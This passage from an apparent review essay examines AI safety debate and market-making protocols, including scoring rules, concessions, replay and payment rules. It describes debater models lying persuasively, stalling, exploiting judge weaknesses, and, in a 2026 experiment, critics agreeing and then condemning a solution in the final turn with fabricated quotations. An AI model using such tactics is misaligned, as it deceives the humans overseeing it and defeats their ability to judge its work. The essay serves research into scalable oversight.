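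Neither model learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and its Brier score fluctuated without steadily improving. The prover barely changed from the original model, and its average reward was usually negative. Guan and Hou also tried models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, but the estimator's scores still fluctuated and the prover's average reward stayed near zero. Training the largest model for 120 rounds took four days.

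In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the prover's first subclaim did not properly represent the original claim, and the next was not directly related to the first. The estimator gave probabilities near 50% at every level, even though it could read the passage. It may have been honestly unsure, but answers like these would not help anyone tell a sound argument from an obfuscated one.

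Guan and Hou conclude that incentives that work in theory do not automatically produce the intended behaviour in training. They also argue that small models were not the only cause of the failure. Their evidence for this is weak, since the models struggled with the basic tasks of breaking down a claim and judging its parts, and even the largest was far less capable than current leading models. They write in the abstract that the debaters learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses or settled into uninformative behaviour. The second description fits the prover better, because it barely changed in training and so can hardly have learned a new way to exploit its opponent.

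The trial also did not meet the theorem's conditions. The prover's arguments were often incoherent, so they were unlikely to be stable, and the estimator was far from its best possible strategy. Guan and Hou say that the results do not refute the theory. But the failure does illustrate a gap in the proof. The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but not that training will find one.

The trial provides even less evidence about honest uncertainty. Guan and Hou trained the estimator directly on the Brier score, so they did not test whether the prover's challenges and the resulting payoffs would teach it to give honest probabilities. They also did not test it on arguments with deliberately hidden mistakes. They recommend first training an estimator on clear, well-formed subclaims until it is reliably calibrated, and testing it on obfuscated arguments only once training with the prover is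 stable.

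## Can the rules tell an honest change of mind from evasion?

Prover-estimator debate lets a critic express doubt as a probability. In most other versions, debaters make unqualified claims. An honest debater may later need to retract one, and the judge may be unable to tell this from evasion. Researchers have looked for rules that let honest debaters change their answers with little penalty, without giving liars much advantage, but they have tested few of them.

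### Conceding an objection

In the 2019 rules, each debater supports its position with two to four short claims, and its opponent can object to any of them. The debater then either concedes each objection, which makes the objection part of the debater's own argument, or challenges it. A challenged objection may become the subject of the next round, and whoever wins that round wins the whole debate.

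An honest debater can use this rule to correct a minor error without appearing to contradict itself. Suppose it argues that a program cannot crash, partly because the login page rejects empty forms, and its opponent shows that the page accepts them. If a later check catches every empty form, the honest debater can concede the point and keep a sound argument. A liar can also concede minor points, but it cannot concede an objection that removes the only support for its false answer. The rule therefore favours an honest debater whose main answer is right, but one whose main answer is wrong faces the same choice as the liar.

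The judge also has to decide what a concession means. If the debaters have no objections left to argue about, the judge must assume under the rules that each conceded objection would probably have succeeded in a debate. Barnes and colleagues were "pretty sure" that this was wrong, because debaters choose which objections to raise and concede according to their chances of winning. A dishonest debater with a 10% chance of winning should raise any objection with a better than 10% chance of success. The honest debater should challenge that objection only if they are more likely to win the argument over it than to win the debate after conceding it.

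Suppose the liar raises an objection that would succeed 20% of the time. The honest debater would then win 80% of the time by challenging it. If the honest debater concedes instead, its chance of winning depends on how the judge interprets the concession. The figures below are invented.

| Honest debater's response | Its chance of winning if the judge thinks little of a concession | Its chance of winning if the judge assumes the objection was probably right |
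|---|---|---|
| Concede | 88% | 75% |
| Challenge | 80% | 80% |

If the judge gives little weight to a concession, the honest debater should concede even an objection that it thinks is probably wrong. If the judge follows the instruction, the debater should challenge that objection. How the judge should interpret a concession depends on how debaters decide when to concede, and that decision depends on how the judge will interpret it. Barnes and colleagues recognised this circularity but had no solution. They used these rules in human debates, but mostly on questions that the honest debater understood well, and they did not measure how concessions affected verdicts.

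A later version of the rules made imprecise answers easier to defend. Barnes and Christiano had debaters argue about which of two answers was better, instead of whether a claim was true. Their example is the question of whether the King of France is bald. France has no king, so "yes" and "no" are both misleading, and a debater who points this out gives a better answer than either. A liar can be vague too, but a vague answer should lose to a more helpful one if the judge can tell which is more helpful.

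### Replaying the debate

Backtracking was one of two substitutes the 2019 team used for cross-examining a saved copy of a human debater. When a debater answers a question about an earlier statement in a way the opponent did not expect, the debate returns to the round in which the debater made the statement. The debater confirms what they meant, and the opponent can then make different moves based on that answer.

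An unexpected answer therefore brings the debater no direct penalty. An honest debater that expressed itself badly can clarify what it meant, and its opponent can respond to the clarified version. A liar can also choose a new meaning, but must then keep to it while the opponent attacks whichever part of the argument that meaning makes false. Once a debate finishes without backtracking, each side has in effect predicted every answer it needed from the other, much as if both had committed to those answers at the start.

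Honest debaters sometimes need to revise their arguments for other reasons. Barnes and Christiano describe a partly finished honest argument about icebergs that would probably have lost if the judge had examined one claim. The debater had not thought carefully enough about which Wikipedia quotations would be available to support that claim, and would have had to rebuild that part of the argument to cover all the forces on the iceberg. A judge comparing the two versions would have seen the debater change its argument after running into trouble, as dishonest debaters also do.

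A debater that expects to lose could keep demanding replays to prevent the debate from ending. The team therefore relied on good faith, and asked debaters to tell each other in advance as much as possible about how they would answer questions. This was reasonable for colleagues testing a method together, but an AI system in training has no reason to act in good faith unless the reward gives it one. Neither of the team's write-ups reports how often debaters backtracked or whether backtracking improved verdicts.

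### Paying to continue

Recursion payments are another way to deal with stalling. In debates where each round examines one part of the round before, a dishonest debater could keep asking the same question whenever it chose the next topic, so the debate might never reach a claim small enough for the judge to settle. Under the rule that Barnes and Christiano adopted, both debaters say at the end of each round whether they would give up a small part of their score to continue. If neither would, the debate ends. If only one would, it gives up the points and chooses the next topic. If both would, one is chosen at random.

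Suppose a debater earns one point for winning and loses 0.01 points for each extra round it requests. A liar that uses 50 extra rounds to ask the same question loses half a point. An honest debater that has changed its mind can request one to explain why, and should do so if the explanation would raise its chance of winning by more than one percentage point.

Deducting points for continuing the debate also discourages a debater that knows an argument is wrong but not where. If one of 1,024 claims is false and the debater has no idea which, a random pick has about a 0.1% chance of finding it. The expected gain is about 0.001 points, so the debater should not give up 0.01 points to continue. The debate would then end with the bad argument unrefuted. A smaller deduction would keep the debater searching, but a debater that stalled would also lose fewer points. Barnes and Christiano do not say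 how large the deduction should be or report what effect it had.

### Allowing a margin of error

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, gives the most precise rule for judging uncertain answers. The paper considers tasks whose steps can have random answers, such as asking a randomly chosen person for a judgment. In its example, a review of research on whether caffeine helps college students learn, the first debater leaves out one study and says there is a 75% chance that a person would find a clear flaw in the study's methods. If the second debater disputes this, human raters examine the study. The first debater wins if the share of raters who find the flaw is close enough to 75%.

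How close it must be depends on a number K, which measures how much small errors in the steps can affect the final result. A task is K-Lipschitz if changing the probabilities of the random answers by at most some amount changes the probability of a final "yes" by less than K times that amount.

1. Multiply K by 150 and round up to get a whole number, d.
2. If the second debater disputes a probability, take 192 × d² × log 100 fresh samples of that step.
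3. The first debater loses if its stated probability differs from the sample average by 1/(4d) or more.

Setting K to 1 gives a d of 150 and a margin of 1/600, or about 0.17 percentage points. The number of samples is then about 20 million, assuming a natural logarithm. Doubling K halves the margin and quadruples the number of samples.

The theorem's main attraction is that the number of samples does not grow with the length of the task. But nobody could collect 20 million opinions on one study. Brown-Cohen and colleagues chose these numbers to make a proof work, and a version they checked by computer uses different ones. A practical version might ask 100 raters and allow a margin of ten percentage points. A debater that correctly said 75% would lose by chance about 3% of the time.

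By contrast, a judge who compared ten of these answers word for word would nearly always find a contradiction. Under the margin rule, the same disagreement counts in favour of a debater that predicted it.

A liar could overstate every probability by slightly less than the margin. The condition on K is meant to stop these small errors from adding up. With a margin of 1/(600K), overstating every step by that amount changes the final probability by less than 1/600. The margin is useful only if K is small, as it is when the task is to average the answers to a yes-or-no question across a large group. If each answer has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, the average will be off by at most about 0.1 percentage points. But if the task is to say whether the number of "yes" answers is odd, a single error reverses the result. With 1,000 people and the same error rate, the answer would be right only about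 57% of the time.

The rules also stop a liar from stating an accurate probability and then choosing whichever outcome suits it. Each debater gets a random number between 0 and 1 from a copy of the other. The two numbers are added and any whole part is dropped, so 0.6 and 0.7 give 0.3. If the result is no higher than the stated probability, the outcome is "yes". As long as one of the copies picks its number at random, neither debater can control the result.

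The margin helps a debater much less when it is unsure of the probability. If it thinks raters might find a flaw either 60% or 80% of the time and honestly answers 70%, it loses either way, even with a practical margin of nearly ten points. The theory assumes that debaters can predict human judgments very accurately, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether approximate predictions would be enough.

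The theorem guarantees that an honest debater following the rules wins at least 60% of the time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. Repeating the debate 101 times and taking the majority verdict would raise this to about 98%. The paper proves that this honest strategy exists, but does not test whether a model would learn it through training.

### Making it cheaper to admit a mistake

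All these rules still give a losing debater a reason to keep arguing. In a zero-sum debate, a debater that admits its answer was wrong loses, while a false reply might still persuade the judge. In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Demski (2020) proposed scoring each turn separately so that a losing debater would do better to concede.

After each turn, the judge decides whether the debater has refuted the previous argument, assuming that nobody will refute the new one. A debater gains one point for a convincing refutation, and the opponent loses two. A debater that concedes or says something unconvincing gets no points for that turn.

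In Demski's example, someone finds $100 and asks how to spend it. The first debater suggests buying a kitten. The second objects that the person may have to move to a flat that bans pets, and suggests taking doughnuts to work instead. The judge agrees, so the first debater loses two points and the second gains one. The first debater then points out that a friend could take the kitten, and that the person's colleagues are too health-conscious to eat many doughnuts. The judge agrees again and the points go the other way. The second debater concedes and loses nothing more.

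The double penalty is supposed to make conceding better than lying. A debater that lies persuasively earns one point at first, but may lose points later if its opponent exposes the lie.

| Chance that the opponent exposes the lie | Average payoff from lying if exposure costs one point | Average payoff from lying if exposure costs two points |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.25 | −0.5 |
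| 100% | 0 | −1 |

Conceding always earns zero. If the penalty for exposure is one point, lying is at least as good as conceding, no matter how likely exposure is. If the penalty is two points, lying is better than conceding only when the chance of exposure is below 50%. The debate might end before the opponent can reply, which reduces the chance of exposure.

The double penalty can also deter an honest debater from replying. In the comments on Demski's post, Rohin Shah pointed out that if the first debater lied, the second might concede even with a sound reply, because the first could answer that reply with another persuasive lie. The double penalty applies to the second debater too, so it should concede if its opponent has more than a 50% chance of persuading the judge that a true reply is false. The judge would then see a concession and no refutation of the original lie. Demski agreed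 that this was "really bad", because the scoring would work only if the chance of such a false refutation were below 50% in every case.

Shah also argued that if debaters can find a convincing reply to every argument, true or false, nothing in the game separates honesty from dishonesty, so no way of scoring the judge's decisions can make honesty the only stable strategy. Shah added that if some true arguments have no convincing reply and the debate is long enough, ordinary zero-sum scoring already favours honesty. Demski later added a note to the post conceding that it gave little reason to prefer the new scoring. The remaining hope was that training would find true refutations more easily than false ones.

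Vojtěch Kovařík had earlier warned that debaters whose interests are not fully opposed may stop pointing out each other's mistakes. Suppose a debater notices a serious flaw that is hard to explain. Mentioning it would raise their chance of winning by five percentage points, but would have a 10% chance of confusing the judge. The debater should mention the flaw if confusing the judge leads to a draw, but may do better to say nothing if it makes both debaters lose. Demski accepted that this concern applied to the new scoring whenever debaters were not already being honest. The post gives no method for training debaters to reach the honest outcome, and nobody in the discussion reported testing the scoring.

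### Predicting where the judge will end up

Changing one's mind is part of the task in market making, an alternative to debate that Hubinger (2020) proposed in *AI safety via market making*. Market making uses two models with different jobs.

1. A predictor says how likely the judge is to answer "yes" to a question once the judge has seen all the arguments.
2. An adversary writes whatever will move the judge's belief as far as possible from that prediction.
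3. The predictor reads the new argument and makes a new prediction.
4. These steps repeat until the predictions stop changing.

Training rewards the predictor for how close each prediction is to what the judge believes after reading all the adversary's arguments. After training, developers keep the predictor and discard the adversary. Hubinger compares the predictor to someone who sets prices in a market, and the adversary to a trader who profits by moving them.

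A predictor that moves from 70% to 30% after reading a good argument does not have to defend the 70%. It loses something because its first prediction was wrong, but it would lose more by repeating it. Sticking to the first prediction therefore has no advantage unless the judge also resists changing views.

The predictor's goal is to match the judge's final belief, which may differ from the truth. If the predictor is 90% sure that a program can crash but expects the judge to settle on 40%, its best answer is 40%. An early commenter on the post also worried that people can stop changing their minds without reaching the right answer. The commenter added that the adversary would look for the most persuasive arguments, which may not be the most relevant.

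The commenter also expected market making to handle fewer problems than debate. To add up 1,024 numbers when each argument can cover only two of them, a judge in market making would need to see about 1,000 arguments. In a debate, the judge would need only about ten, because the debaters can narrow their disagreement to a single sum.

The adversary's freedom to change direction is harder to control. Suppose it is rewarded for the size of each move in the judge's view, and it has two pieces of evidence that together would move the judge from 70% to 30%. If it reveals both at once, it earns 40 points. If it first reveals a misleading piece that moves the judge to 90%, and then the other, it earns 20 points and then 60, for a total of 80. Hubinger therefore requires the adversary to optimise only for its current step, and proposes using the predictor to check that it does. The proposal also allows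 cross-examination of the adversary's earlier arguments, so a contradiction counts against the model that is trying to persuade the judge.

Evidence from working systems is limited. Holmes (2024), in *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making*, built a small demonstration with publicly available language models but did not train them. Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, tested market making on 16 models from the GPT, Qwen and Llama families, also without training them. One copy of a model gave an answer with a probability, and another tried to move that probability as far as possible. The two copies continued until the last three probabilities were within 20 percentage points of one another or the first copy had given ten answers.

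Gho and colleagues compared the accuracy of models' first and last answers on five sets of questions about facts, common sense and ethics. Letting models revise their answers raised accuracy in 58 of the 80 combinations of model and question set. Qwen models gained between six and ten percentage points on average, depending on the question set, while gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b each became less accurate on four of the five sets. Persuasive opponents sometimes led models to abandon correct answers.

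The stopping rule could also end a discussion before the model had settled on an answer. Probabilities of 45%, 65% and 55% would satisfy the rule, although they fall on both sides of 50%. The results cover accuracy, not the calibration of the final probabilities. Gho and colleagues also assumed that both copies would act in good faith and did not test what happens when one tries to deceive.

### Penalising bad critiques and sharing the last word

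The most recent proposals address a change of mind that looked like a tactic. In the July 2026 training experiment with Qwen models, critics learned to agree with a solution and then condemn it in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The researchers suggested that critics could receive a large penalty if the proposer shows that a critique is unfounded, or that both sides could make their final statements at the same time.

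A penalty would discourage invented objections, but the larger it is, the surer an honest critic must be before objecting. Suppose a critic scores 0.125 points more by objecting than by agreeing with the solution, but loses one point if the judge decides the objection is unfounded. The critic should object only if the chance of losing the point is below about 11%. A critic that had found a real flaw but had a 15% chance of failing to convince the judge would score better on average by agreeing.

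The proposer would also have a reason to call every objection unfounded, and the same judge that the bad critiques had misled would decide whether it was right. Developers could limit the penalty to errors that software can detect, such as quotations that do not appear in the solution. That would catch some of the fabrications in Google DeepMind's experiment without punishing a critic for an honest mistake in reasoning.

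*Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* (2026) describes American policy debate, where speakers present their arguments in opening speeches and may not add new ones in later rebuttals. The side defending the proposal also speaks last. If the judge enforced these rules, a critic could not save its main attack for the end, but an honest critic that found a real mistake only on its second reading could not mention it either.

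Ethan Elasky, a former competitive debater who now works on AI debate, suggested a looser rule in the comments. Debaters could raise new arguments only in their first speech or in direct response to something new from the other side. This would let an honest critic react to a new claim, but not report a flaw it had found by thinking for longer.

Simultaneous final statements would stop the critic from tailoring its last words to the proposer's, but the critic could still reverse its position, and the proposer would still have no chance to answer. Elasky also warned that both sides might save their best arguments for the end. He suggested recursion payments as another remedy, which would let a proposer falsely accused in the final turn pay for another round. An honest critic that had changed its mind could use that round to show the judge the flaw it had found.

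Elasky also noted that letting debaters concede makes little sense in this kind of debate unless they get a reward for it, and the critics in the July experiment got none. The team has not reported results for either of its own remedies and does not yet know whether such changes would make the method reliable or only replace obvious failures with subtler ones.
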